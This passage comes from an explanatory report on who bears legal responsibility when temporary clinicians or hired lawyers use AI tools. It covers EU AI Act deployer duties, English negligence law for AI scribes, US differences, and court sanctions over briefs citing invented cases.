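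The European Commission's *Article 26* is much more demanding, but it covers only high-risk systems. It requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A locum who understands a triage tool perfectly but has no authority to overrule it, and doesn't know whom to call, does not meet this requirement. The deployer must also monitor the system, stop using it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep the logs under the deployer's control for at least six months.

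Six months is a short time to keep logs when the work is temporary. If a patient complains a year after a locum's only weekend at a hospital, the hospital may have lawfully deleted the logs. National law can set a longer period, and a careful host would keep the logs for as long as patients can sue.

No deployer has to comply with Article 26 yet. It would have applied to some systems from August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

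- From 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as employment, access to essential services and the administration of justice.
- From 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products such as medical devices.

The amendments did not change the wording of the oversight duty, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces. Even then, many AI scribes may fall outside the duty. Software that only transcribes speech will probably never be high-risk, but a product that suggests diagnoses probably will be, because it needs an independent assessment as a medical device.

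### A locum's own chatbot

Suppose a locum at a hospital in Dublin pays for a chatbot subscription. At the end of a busy clinic, the locum pastes in notes about a patient and asks for a discharge letter. The hospital has never approved the chatbot and doesn't know anyone is using it.

The locum is probably the deployer. The exception for personal use doesn't apply, because writing a patient's letter is professional work, whoever pays for the subscription. The hospital could also be a deployer, because it directs the locum's work and the letter goes out in its name. That depends largely on what "under its authority" means, which the Act doesn't define. A hospital that had banned such tools could argue that it had no authority over this one, but the argument would be weak if its consultants had watched locums use chatbots for months and said nothing.

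Whether anyone had a duty to train the locum depends on who counts as the deployer. The literacy duty in Article 4 covers a deployer's staff and the people who use AI on its behalf. If the locum is the only deployer, the duty has no practical effect because there is nobody else to train. The agency has no duty under Article 4 because it neither supplied nor used the chatbot. A hospital that bans personal tools may therefore have a lighter duty under Article 4 than one that tolerates them. It would still be wise to tell locums about the ban, since someone who arrives for one shift is unlikely to have read the policy.

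European data protection law, which the UK largely kept after Brexit, gives the main duties to the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The hospital is the controller of its patient records. The locum made a separate decision to copy details into a private account, and may have become a controller too. The chatbot company now also holds the data, without any contract with the hospital. If a patient asks the hospital for everything it holds about them, the hospital may not know that the copy exists.

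The hospital would struggle to put all the blame on the locum. Australian and European law differ, but a European regulator would probably ask what the organisation had done to prevent the upload, as OVIC did in the Victorian child protection case.

England has no AI Act, so the case there would depend on data protection law, professional standards and guidance. NHS England does not intend its scribe guidance for people who use unauthorised applications, though it warns managers that some users will do so. It is reasonable not to publish instructions for forbidden tools, but this leaves the riskiest use with the least guidance. The GMC has no specific rule on personal subscriptions either, so a locum would have to work out the answer from general duties on confidentiality and competence.

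Suppose instead that the hospital has installed its own scribe, but nobody showed the locum how it works. The locum signs a letter in which the scribe has left out an allergy.

| Question | Locum's own chatbot | Hospital's scribe, without training |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the deployer? | Probably the locum; the hospital too if it allowed the use | The hospital |
| Who controls the patient data? | The hospital for its records, and probably the locum for the copy | The hospital |
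| Who should have trained the locum? | Perhaps nobody under the AI Act, if the locum is the only deployer | The hospital |
| Who can retrieve what the tool received? | The locum or the chatbot company | The hospital or its supplier, if they kept it |
| What should the locum have done? | Asked whether the hospital had approved the tool | Asked for training, or written the letter unaided |

The hospital is plainly more at fault, because it chose the AI scribe and the locum was using it on the hospital's behalf. The softer wording of Article 4 gives the hospital a partial defence, since one untrained locum doesn't prove that it took no measures. But a training programme that leaves out all temporary staff would be hard to defend.

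The locum's share of the blame depends on what reading the letter would have revealed. A locum who signed without reading it would be at fault in almost any system. One who read it carefully, but did not know that this scribe tends to drop information from patients who speak quickly, has a much better excuse. Training is partly meant to teach staff about such flaws.

### How common is unapproved use?

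Many doctors use AI, but the published figures give little indication of how many use it without permission. The General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* cites an Alan Turing Institute survey of nearly 1,000 doctors, 29% of whom had used some form of AI in the previous 12 months. A separate 2024 survey of GPs found that a fifth used it in clinical practice, and the Clinical Services Journal's *Fifth of GPs using AI despite lack of guidance* reported that they often had no clear policy at work. The same journal's *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* gave a later figure of more than a quarter.

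ChatGPT was the most popular tool in the 2024 survey, according to Pulse, a magazine for GPs. That suggests many GPs were using a general chatbot and not a product their practice had assessed for clinical work. It doesn't prove this, because a practice can approve ChatGPT for some tasks, and GPs break no rule where their practice has no policy. These surveys also predate the supplier registry, and their headline results do not separate locums from other doctors. Locums may use personal tools more than other doctors do, since they can take a subscription from one hospital to the next, or they may be more cautious, because so many already expect to take the blame.

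Permanent doctors share some of that fear. *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) reports research by MDDUS, a medical defence organisation, in which doctors worried that poorly introduced tools would leave them responsible for errors in AI output.

Regulators have begun to receive complaints about clinicians' use of AI. Patient Safety Learning (2026) summarises figures from *First complaints made over clinician use of AI*, a report in the health service trade journal HSJ. The General Medical Council received eight complaints about doctors' alleged inappropriate use of AI in 2025 and six more in the first half of 2026. It closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated two, one of which was still open in July 2026. The Nursing and Midwifery Council had received five referrals since the start of 2025, and one had gone to a full investigation.

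Fourteen complaints in eighteen months is very few for a technology that so many doctors use. Most uses may be harmless, but a patient who receives a wrong letter usually cannot tell that software drafted it, and would complain about the letter rather than the software. Patient Safety Learning does not report whether any of the doctors or nurses were temporary, and its summary includes no disciplinary finding against a temporary clinician over AI.

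## Who pays when a temporary clinician's use of AI harms a patient?

In England, a patient injured by careless NHS treatment can usually claim from the organisation that undertook to treat them, whatever contract the clinician had, and a state scheme normally pays. A clinician's departure therefore affects compensation much less than discipline. The law is less clear on how much of the cost the organisation can recover from the company that made an AI tool, and on whether anyone must pay if the tool fails although nobody was careless. Very few cases about AI have reached the courts, so lawyers apply older cases about doctors, dentists and swimming teachers to these questions.

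An invented case shows how the rules work. A woman with an abscess comes to an NHS hospital in England, where a locum drains it while an AI scribe takes notes. She tells the locum that penicillin once made her throat swell. The reaction happened abroad and is not in her records. The scribe leaves the allergy out of the draft discharge letter. The locum glances at the letter, signs it and finishes the placement that Friday. Ten days later the infection returns. Her GP reads the letter and prescribes flucloxacillin, a type of penicillin. She reacts to it and spends a week in intensive care.

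### What the patient must prove

The locum plainly owed this patient a duty of care, so a negligence claim would depend on whether the locum was careless and whether that caused her injury. Under the Bolam test, English courts judge a doctor's care by whether a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the doctor did. That opinion must also withstand logical analysis. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, expects the test to remain central when a claim involves AI.

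In its guidance on AI scribes, NHS England expects users to review every draft, so a locum who barely read the letter would struggle to show reasonable care. Being new to the hospital would not excuse the locum, because English courts have judged doctors by the post they fill rather than their experience since a 1986 Court of Appeal decision about a junior doctor on a baby unit. A lack of training would count against the hospital, but it could also weaken the locum's defence. Clyde & Co write that a professional who does not understand a tool will find it harder to show that they used it with reasonable care.

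To prove causation, the patient must show that a careful doctor's letter would probably have prevented her injury. That is fairly easy here, because a GP who read about a penicillin allergy would not have prescribed flucloxacillin. The GP should also have asked her about allergies before prescribing, but a second person's carelessness does not usually release the first from liability. When two careless people cause a single injury that cannot be divided between them, the patient can recover the full amount from either.

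She could sue the locum personally, but the hospital is the easier target.

### Vicarious liability and its limit

An employer that is vicariously liable pays for an employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. The Supreme Court restated the test in 2023 in BXB, a case in which an elder of a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation had raped a member. A court first asks whether the wrongdoer was an employee or in a relationship akin to employment, and then whether the wrong was closely connected with what they were authorised to do. The elder's relationship with the organisation was close enough to employment, but the rape was not closely enough connected with his role, so the claim failed. Signing discharge letters is clearly part of a hospital doctor's job, so a case about a letter signed by a locum would depend on the first question.

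Vicarious liability does not cover independent contractors. In the UK Supreme Court's *Barclays Bank plc (Appellant) v Various Claimants (Respondents)* (2020), people who had applied for jobs at the bank sought damages over alleged sexual assaults by a doctor, Gordon Bates, during medical examinations the bank required. 1 Crown Office Row (2020), the chambers of the claimants' barristers, counted 126 claimants and dated the alleged assaults to the 1970s and early 1980s. Bates had since died. The court held that the bank was not liable. The bank had arranged the examinations and supplied the forms, but it paid Bates a fee for each report, he could turn work down, and he had other clients. Lady Hale, who gave the judgment, compared him to a window-cleaning company or an auditor.

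Two Supreme Court decisions in 2016 extended vicarious liability, and some lawyers thought the exception for contractors might not survive. Redmond and Cross (2020) report in *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor* that the court unanimously kept it.

Most hospital locums are more like employees than like Bates. The hospital sets their shifts, decides which patients they see and has a consultant supervise them. When an agency supplies the worker, a court may have to decide whether the agency or the hospital counts as the employer for vicarious liability, and it looks mainly at who controlled the work. In 2006, the Court of Appeal held a nightclub liable for a doorman supplied by a security company, because the club's managers directed him. A locum who works through a personal company and chooses every shift is harder to classify. If vicarious liability were the only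 route to compensation, the patient's claim could depend on contracts she had never seen.

### The duty a hospital cannot hand over

A non-delegable duty removes most of that problem. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013). A ten-year-old suffered a severe brain injury in 2000 during a school swimming lesson. The council had hired a contractor to provide the lessons, and neither the teacher nor the lifeguard at the pool worked for the council. Lord Sumption held that an organisation can nevertheless have a duty to make sure that whoever does the work takes reasonable care. Leaving aside cases about highways and hazardous work, he identified five features that such cases share:

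1. The claimant is a patient, a child or someone else who is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant.
2. An existing relationship puts the claimant in the defendant's care, and a court can infer from it a positive duty to protect them.
3. The claimant has no control over whether the defendant does the work itself or uses employees or outsiders.
4. The defendant has handed an outsider an integral part of that duty, together with the control over the claimant that goes with it.
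5. The outsider was careless in that very task and not in some side matter.

The patient with the abscess fits all five. She was in the hospital's care, she did not choose the locum, and telling her GP about her allergies was part of looking after her. Lady Hale added that nobody had seriously suggested it mattered whether a careless nurse worked for the hospital or for an agency.

The duty would probably apply whether the locum used their own chatbot or the hospital's scribe, because either way the carelessness would be in treatment the hospital had undertaken to provide. Banning private chatbots might help a hospital with a privacy regulator, but it would be a weak defence against this patient's claim.

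According to the UK Supreme Court, the duty does not apply to an organisation that merely arranges for somebody else to provide care. Such an organisation is liable for the provider's mistakes only if it was careless itself, for instance in choosing the provider. The Ministry of Defence was therefore not liable for a German hospital that treated soldiers' families under contract. An English hospital was also not liable for an outside laboratory's analysis of a tissue sample, because the patient was not in the hospital's care.

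In *Iris Hughes v Rajendra Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal applied *Woodland*, a case about a school, to self-employed clinicians in a health service practice. Mrs Hughes saw six dentists at the practice, in Kent, between 2009 and 2015 and alleged that four of them had been negligent. The owner, Dr Rattan, employed one of the four, a trainee, and accepted that he was vicariously liable for any negligence by the trainee. The other three were self-employed associates who split their fees equally with him. He argued that for those three the practice was little more than a booking agency.

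The Court of Appeal rejected this. Mrs Hughes had signed a treatment plan that named Dr Rattan and no other dentist. The associates' contracts described patients like her as patients of the practice, and barred any associate who left from treating those patients nearby for two years. The owner therefore owed her a non-delegable duty for all her treatment.

However, the judges decided, "with some hesitation", that the owner was not vicariously liable for the associates. They gave most weight to the associates' freedom to choose their hours and to work for other practices. They also noted that the owner did not control clinical decisions and that the associates carried their own indemnity. The trial judge had reached the opposite conclusion on similar evidence, which shows how unpredictable the line between contractor and quasi-employee remains. The disagreement made no difference to Mrs Hughes,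 since either ground was enough. Whether the dentists had been negligent had not yet been tried, so the court decided only who would be liable if they had.

*Vicarious liability*, by the law firm Bevan Brittan, predicts that the ruling will matter to clinics and healthcare providers of all kinds. Lord Justice Bean declined to decide whether a person who receives only advice in a consultation, and no treatment, counts as a patient for this purpose. That question is important for AI scribes because many of the consultations they record end in advice.

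### What the Taskforce's statement adds

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* sets out how existing law would apply to accidental harm from AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, which published it in July 2026. The statement is not law, and the law firm Mills & Reeve points out in *FutureProof* (2026) that it warns that nobody should rely on it in particular circumstances. Judges may well follow it anyway, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

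An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can be vicariously liable for its errors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *AI and liability* (2026), explains that an employer can still be vicariously liable for a person who misuses AI. If an employed doctor signs an AI scribe's letter without reading it, the hospital is liable for the doctor's carelessness, not for the scribe's error.

The Taskforce left non-delegable duties out of its consultation draft but added them to the final statement. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarises the Taskforce's main example, in which an NHS trust buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms someone, the trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on.

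A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, another law firm's summary, adds that the trust could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. This is a stronger claim than it may seem, because Lord Sumption's fifth feature requires carelessness by the outsider, and software cannot be careless in law. If the developer built and tested the tool with reasonable care and it still failed in a way no reasonable programmer would have predicted, it is hard to say whose negligence the trust would be answering for. A court might judge the tool's output as if a doctor had produced it, or it might decide that nobody had broken a duty. The patient with the abscess does not face this problem, because the locum was careless, but would face it if the locum had read the letter with proper care and still missed the omission.

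The Taskforce also considers missing evidence, which is likely once the clinician has left. The patient says she mentioned penicillin, but the locum remembers nothing and the hospital has deleted the recording. English courts can treat a claimant's evidence benevolently if the defendant's breach of duty made the facts hard to prove. Mandagere reports the Taskforce's suggestion that this principle could apply where a professional should have written down whether they judged an AI output reliable, or a developer should have made a tool record its inputs. The principle may help the patient less if the hospital deleted the recording under a lawful retention policy, because then no breach caused the gap in the evidence.

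If the recording survives, experts could also run it through the same version of the scribe software several times and count how often it omits the allergy. This would help show whether the omission was a rare accident or a fault the supplier should have found.

### The same letter under different contracts

State schemes pay most of these claims. Since 1995, the Clinical Negligence Scheme for Trusts has covered English NHS trusts for the negligence of people they employ or engage, including locums. A parallel scheme has covered NHS general practice, including locum GPs, since April 2019. NHS Resolution, a public body, runs both. Neither generally covers private practice.

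The table applies the rules to the patient's claim. The GP appears in the last column of every row because the GP's failure to ask about allergies contributed to the same injury.

| Who signed the letter | Organisation to sue, and why | Who normally pays | Whom the payer might pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor employed by the trust | Trust: vicarious liability and non-delegable duty | State scheme for trusts | Scribe's supplier; GP |
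| Agency locum | Trust: non-delegable duty, and probably vicarious liability | State scheme for trusts | Supplier; GP; agency, if it broke its contract |
| Self-employed locum | Trust: non-delegable duty; vicarious liability uncertain | State scheme for trusts | Supplier; GP |
| Locum at a contracted clinic | Clinic: non-delegable duty; perhaps the trust too | Clinic's insurer, or the state scheme if the clinic belongs to it | Supplier; GP; perhaps the locum, under the clinic's contract |

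The patient's position is almost the same in the first three rows. She sues the trust and does not need to know how it hired the doctor. Under long-standing NHS policy, trusts do not recover damages from clinicians covered by their indemnity, so the locum would not normally pay. An agency could be liable for its own carelessness, for example if it never checked that the doctor held a licence, but that would be unrelated to a missing allergy.

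Liability is more complicated when a contracted clinic treats the patient. If the trust accepts her and then pays a private clinic to drain the abscess, the trust has probably delegated part of its own duty and remains liable alongside the clinic. If her GP instead refers her straight to the clinic under a contract with the local NHS body that buys care, that body has arguably only arranged her treatment, as the Ministry of Defence did in Germany. She would then have to rely on the clinic for compensation.

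Private clinics that treat NHS patients have been able to join the state scheme for trusts since 2013, but some rely on commercial insurance. Clyde & Co warn that such policies may contain "silent AI", wording that doesn't clearly cover or exclude losses from decisions made with AI. The clinic would still be liable to the patient during a dispute with its insurer, but the dispute could delay payment, and a small clinic that lost it might go out of business.

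Individual locums face the greatest financial risk in private work. In the Kent dental case, each associate had promised to reimburse the owner for the cost of the associate's negligence. Under a contract like that, the cost falls on the person who signed the letter, and so on that person's indemnity provider. The law requires UK doctors to have adequate cover, and many get it from a defence body, a mutual organisation that supports members in claims and disciplinary cases.

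Membership of a defence body generally covers incidents that happened while the doctor was a member, even if the claim is made years later, which suits doctors who move between jobs. But the help is usually discretionary, so the body can decline to pay. In 2020, a public inquiry into Ian Paterson, a surgeon convicted of wounding patients by performing needless operations, urged the government to reform these arrangements after private patients had difficulty getting compensation.

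### Passing on the bill

The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets someone who has to pay damages recover a share from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. The court sets each share at what it considers just, based mainly on responsibility. Suppose a court awards a patient £100,000 and attributes half the responsibility to the locum's mistake, 30% to the GP's and 20% to the supplier's. The patient can collect the full £100,000 from the trust, which can then claim £30,000 for the GP's share and £20,000 from the supplier. If the supplier has gone out of business, the patient still gets the full amount. The trust normally has two years from the judgment or settlement to bring its claim. Since NHS Resolution runs the schemes for both hospitals and general practice, the £30,000 would only move between public funds.

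The £20,000 is the difficult part because the 1978 Act helps the trust only if the patient could have sued the supplier herself, which requires that the supplier owed her a duty of care and broke it. As A&O Shearman explain, the Taskforce thinks that the developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, cause harm and be hard for radiologists to detect. Dropped allergies fit that description well, because an omission leaves nothing on the page that looks wrong. The Taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has sent out updates to deal with risks.

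The supplier would reply that its instructions told doctors to check every draft. It may also have built the scribe on another company's general-purpose model. The Taskforce thinks the maker of such a model would be unlikely to owe a duty for uses it could not have foreseen. A&O Shearman call the companies between the model maker and the customer the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to customers while their own suppliers disclaim liability to them.

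A trust is better placed if its contract requires the supplier to cover losses from faults in the scribe, because it can then enforce that promise without proving negligence. Whether the trust recovers its losses, and how much, depends on the terms it negotiated when it bought the tool, including any cap. A locum will rarely have seen that contract, let alone be able to enforce it.

### The "liability sink" argument

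*Closing the AI liability gap*, published in June 2026 by Medical Protection, a large defence body, warns that clinicians could become a "liability sink", the obvious target for damages when an AI tool they barely control makes a mistake. A doctor can be sued for following a bad suggestion or for rejecting a good one. The paper includes AI scribes among the tools that could lead to such claims. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a similar idea, but it concerns blame in general rather than damages.

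The paper gives two invented cases. In one, a GP follows software that recommends too high a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, and the patient bleeds internally and needs surgery. In the other, software and then a radiologist miss signs of lung cancer on an X-ray, and the patient later dies. Medical Protection say that current law risks leaving the doctor wholly liable in both cases, although they accept that the doctor should bear part of the responsibility.

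The proposed remedy is a law that treats AI systems as products under strict liability. A patient would have to prove that a tool was defective and caused harm, but not that its maker was careless. Britain has such a law, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it was written for physical goods. The Act might cover an X-ray machine with built-in AI but probably does not cover an AI scribe supplied as software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software, forbids makers to contract out of liability, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases that are too technical for the claimant to prove. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Medical Protection expect it to take effect in Northern Ireland that day, so a patient in Belfast may have a claim against a scribe's supplier that a patient in Liverpool lacks.

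SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concluded that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Mishcon de Reya quote the Taskforce as seeing "no conceptual reason" why negligence law cannot apply. The Taskforce accepts that opaque software makes causation harder to prove, but considers this no worse than the problems judges have handled in other fields, such as industrial disease.

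The two bodies are partly answering different questions. The Taskforce asks whether a court could reach a decision, while Medical Protection asks whether the right party would end up paying. The Taskforce is more persuasive about NHS patients, because the non-delegable duty gives them a solvent defendant. Medical Protection's warning about doctors is less accurate for NHS care in England, where a state scheme would normally pay the damages for the GP and the radiologist in its examples, although they might still face a complaint or a disciplinary case. The warning is more accurate for private practice, but the defence bodies pay many of the claims there, so Medical Protection has a financial interest in making developers pay a share.

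Its case is strongest on recovering money from developers. Mills & Reeve report that the Taskforce itself concludes that most standalone software falls outside the 1987 Act, so anyone without a contract with the developer generally has to prove negligence to recover money from it. Strict liability would make recovery easier for the NHS as well as for patients. But it would not protect every locum, because the supplier could argue that a draft which a doctor is supposed to check is not defective just because it contains a mistake, and a court could still hold that the locum should have read it.

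The law may change in any case. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, is reviewing product liability, including whether it should cover software. In June 2026, Medical Protection expected a public consultation in the second half of the year.

### What would differ in the United States

In the United States, who pays varies by state, because each state makes most of its own injury law. Many hospital doctors, including most locums, are independent contractors, and a hospital is not ordinarily liable for a contractor's negligence. The main exception is apparent agency, which makes a hospital liable if it presented the doctor as its own and the patient reasonably relied on that. The Illinois Supreme Court accepted this doctrine in 1993 for emergency patients who neither knew nor should have known that their doctor was a contractor.

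In 1998 the Texas Supreme Court showed how easily a hospital can defeat such a claim. An emergency patient had fallen seriously ill after a spider bite that the doctors misjudged. The court held that the hospital had done enough by stating on signs and in a consent form that its emergency doctors were independent contractors. It also refused to impose a non-delegable duty. Alaska's highest court had imposed one on hospitals for emergency care in 1987, but the state's legislature later limited it. So if the woman with the abscess had been treated in a Texas hospital with such signs, she might have had a claim only against the locum, unless she could show that the hospital itself had been careless in choosing the scribe or training its users.

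A patient may also be able to sue the hospital for negligent credentialing, which means carelessly allowing the doctor to practise there. In a 1981 Wisconsin case, a hospital had appointed a surgeon without checking his history, and enquiries would have revealed that other hospitals had restricted or refused him. Federal law supports these claims by presuming that a hospital that fails to search the National Practitioner Data Bank knew what was in it. Some states, including Utah, do not allow such claims. Elsewhere, they are poorly suited to a case about a single omitted allergy, because a locum with a clean record can still sign a letter without reading it. They would be more useful if earlier hospitals had recorded that the doctor repeatedly signed inaccurate notes.

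American locums usually have private malpractice insurance, often through the agency, and policies commonly pay up to $1 million for each claim. Many are "claims-made" policies, which pay only if the policy is still running when the claim arrives. A doctor who leaves needs an extension, called tail cover, for claims that arrive later. If neither the locum nor the agency has bought it, a patient who sues two years later may win against a doctor who has no insurance for the claim.

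## What have courts done when a hired lawyer's AI work was false?

American courts have mostly punished the lawyer who signed the document, regardless of who drafted it or what software they used. Courts can act within weeks because the signature identifies one person who had a duty to check the contents. In two 2025 cases, the judge did not penalize the contract lawyer who wrote the brief.

### What a lawyer certifies by signing

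Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in US federal courts, a lawyer who signs or files a document certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The lawyer certifies this only to the best of their knowledge, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", and does not guarantee that every statement is right. But a lawyer who has not read the cases cited has hardly made a reasonable inquiry, so even one invented case can be enough to show a breach.

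The judge applies an objective test of whether a reasonable lawyer would have filed the document, so an honest belief that it was sound is normally no defence. Courts dismiss that excuse as "an empty head and a pure heart". Good faith can still reduce the penalty, which must be no greater than needed to deter the lawyer and others from similar conduct.

The duty is also personal. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the signer cannot leave the checking to a partner or a trusted subordinate. The signer may hand the research to an employee, a freelancer, another firm or a chatbot, but still answers for the result. The judge doesn't have to work out which of them invented a case, which removes much of the problem of many hands. "Of counsel" lawyers, who are often part-time or occasional advisers, can also face sanctions for what they sign, as the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court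 for the western states, held in a case unrelated to AI.

### A brief bought for $750

In January 2025 Felipe Millan asked a federal court in New Mexico to review the detention of his client, Azadeh Dehghani, whom the US government was trying to remove from the country. The government removed her on 25 February, and the court asked whether there was still a case to decide. Millan had other hearings and little time, so he bought a response through LAWCLERK, a platform where lawyers hire freelance lawyers. He paid $750 and did not charge Dehghani for it. His paralegal handled the emails with the freelancer. Millan changed little except the brief's formatting, read none of the cases it cited, and filed it on 7 March.

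Three days later, the government's lawyers reported that they could not find many of the cases cited in the brief. The judge could not find several of them either, and told Millan to produce copies or appear in person. According to the sanctions order, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), six of the cases did not exist, and Millan admitted that another 13 citations did not support the brief's claims. When his staff asked the freelancer for copies, she sent seven cases whose names and citations did not match those in the brief. Millan filed "corrected" citations, but later said these were the real cases he thought came closest to the invented ones.

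According to Millan, the freelancer told his staff that he should have reviewed the brief before filing it. She also said that everything she had used to write it was gone, because LAWCLERK's policy was to destroy such material. The order does not quote the policy, which may be meant to protect clients' confidential information. Destroying the material removed the best evidence of where the false cases came from, such as drafts, searches and any prompts.

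The record does not establish that anyone used AI. Magistrate Judge Damian Martinez wrote that the six cases were "likely the handiwork" of ChatGPT or a similar program. Strickland, the district judge who reviewed his decision, was more careful, writing in *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025) that it is "not certain that AI was in fact used" and that Millan apparently did not use it himself. Neither order mentions a prompt, a log or an admission by the freelancer. Montage Legal Group's *Dehghani v. Castro*, a commentary by another supplier of freelance lawyers, nevertheless presents AI use as fact. AI is the most likely explanation for six realistic cases that do not exist, but the sanction did not depend on whether AI was used.

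Martinez fined Millan $1,500 on 2 April, less than four weeks after the filing. He had announced $2,000 at the hearing but reduced the fine to twice what Millan had paid for the brief. He also ordered Millan to take a one-hour course, report himself to the disciplinary boards in New Mexico and Texas, report the freelancer to the board in New York, and send the order to LAWCLERK.

Millan objected mainly to having to report himself. He argued that he had not invented the cases, had not expected a licensed lawyer to do so, and had been candid about the mistake. Strickland upheld the order in May because good faith did not excuse the breach. Millan might have done better in New York, where the federal appeals court generally requires bad faith when a judge raises a Rule 11 sanction without a motion from the other side, as Martinez did. In March 2026, in a case that did not involve AI, that court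 reversed a $500 fine because the lawyer had not acted in bad faith, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Behind Starbucks Labeling Challenge Gets Sanctions Lifted* (2026).

### A contractor who had been warned

The second case involved a firm that had taken more precautions. Maren Bam's firm handled disability benefit claims across the country and used contract lawyers to write briefs. For Argelia Mavy's claim, it hired an experienced contractor and forwarded her a court's warning about AI and invented cases, and the contractor acknowledged it. The warning was apparently a May bulletin from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico (2025), where Millan had filed his brief. A lawyer on the firm's staff then edited the brief. She was supposed to spot-check the citations, but the brief was already late, and Bam signed it.

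In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona reviewed all 19 of the brief's citations in a table. Only five to seven were sound. Three were to nonexistent cases that the brief attributed to three real Arizona judges. Bam said she had relied in good faith on the contractor and the firm's internal review. The judge answered that Bam had chosen to leave the checking to others and then to sign the brief, so the breach could not be called unintentional.

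The judge removed Bam from the case and struck the brief, but did not fine her. Bam also had to write to the three judges and send the order to every judge in every case she was handling. The court notified the bar association that licenses her. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Week, Another AI Hallucination Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, reports that Bam said she would fight the order. The Arizona court vacated part of the order in January 2026, so some of these sanctions may no longer stand.

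The judge made no finding about AI and did not think one was necessary. The contractor had not admitted using it, although Bam wrote in her list of corrections that AI had probably invented the three missing cases. Bam blacked out the contractor's name in the documents she filed, and the judge did not object because Rule 11 applies to the signer. The firm ended the contract, but the contractor had been assigned filings in other cases, and nothing in Bam's response suggested that anyone had rechecked them. This was one reason the judge wanted every other judge to see the order.

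### Two lawyers who did not sign

In spring 2026 two courts punished lawyers who had not signed the false documents. Lenden Webb runs a small California law firm. In July 2025 his colleague Katherine Cervantes signed a brief that cited one nonexistent case and misrepresented another. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sanctioned her that September in *Hill v. Workday* (2025). In April 2026 the same court fined Webb $1,001 for failing to supervise her and barred his firm from paying the fine (*Hill v. Workday*, 2026). California lawyers generally have to report court fines of $1,000 or more to the State Bar, which may explain the amount.

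Webb was listed as a lawyer in the case but had not read the brief or supervised her use of the firm's AI research tool. He told the judge that a sales representative had said there was "no way" the tool could invent cases. Rule 11 did not apply because it exempts motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. The judge relied on the court's inherent power and on its local rules, which require lawyers to follow California's professional standards. Under those standards, a supervising lawyer must make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues follow them. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports that fines imposed mainly for poor supervision appear to be rare.

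Timothy Murphy, who was further from the false work, was local counsel in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, was not a member of the court's bar. Such a lawyer can ask to appear in a single case but must usually work with a local lawyer. *Parade of Horribles* (2026), on the Washington State Bar's blog NWSidebar, counts 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations in briefs filed over five months. The court dismissed the claims for good. It also ordered Brigandi to pay a $15,500 penalty and $80,498.72 towards the other side's legal fees, according to *AI Hallucination Sanctions*, a guide by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

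Murphy had to pay $14,205.66, or 15% of those fees, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026). A local rule required him to participate meaningfully in the case. He said he had mostly helped with settlement strategy, had no part in the briefs, and did not know the rule required him to review them. *The Perils Of Pro Hac* (2026), a post on the legal blog Simple Justice, describes local counsel's role as mostly submitting the application and answering questions about local practice. That may be the custom, but the rule would give the court little protection if it required nothing more.

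### What happens to the person who wrote it

Courts do penalize drafters who appear in the case themselves. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a 2025 case in Wyoming that Martinez used as a guide, the lawyer who drafted the motions paid a larger fine than the two who signed them without checking. Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides + "Rubberstamp[ing]" by "Local Counsel* describes a similar result in Mississippi.

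| Case | Who drafted the false work | What the court did about the drafter | What it did to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dehghani* | Freelancer hired through a platform | Ordered Millan to report her to New York's board | Fined the signer $1,500; ordered a course and self-reports |
| *Mavy* | Contract lawyer | Nothing | Removed the signer from the case; notified her bar (order later vacated in part) |
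| *Hill* | Colleague, who also signed | Sanctioned her | Fined her supervisor $1,001 |
| *Wadsworth* | Lawyer appearing in the case | Fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case | Fined two other signers $1,000 each |
| Mississippi case | Two lawyers appearing in the case | Fined them $2,500 and $3,500 | Fined local counsel $1,000 each and disqualified them |

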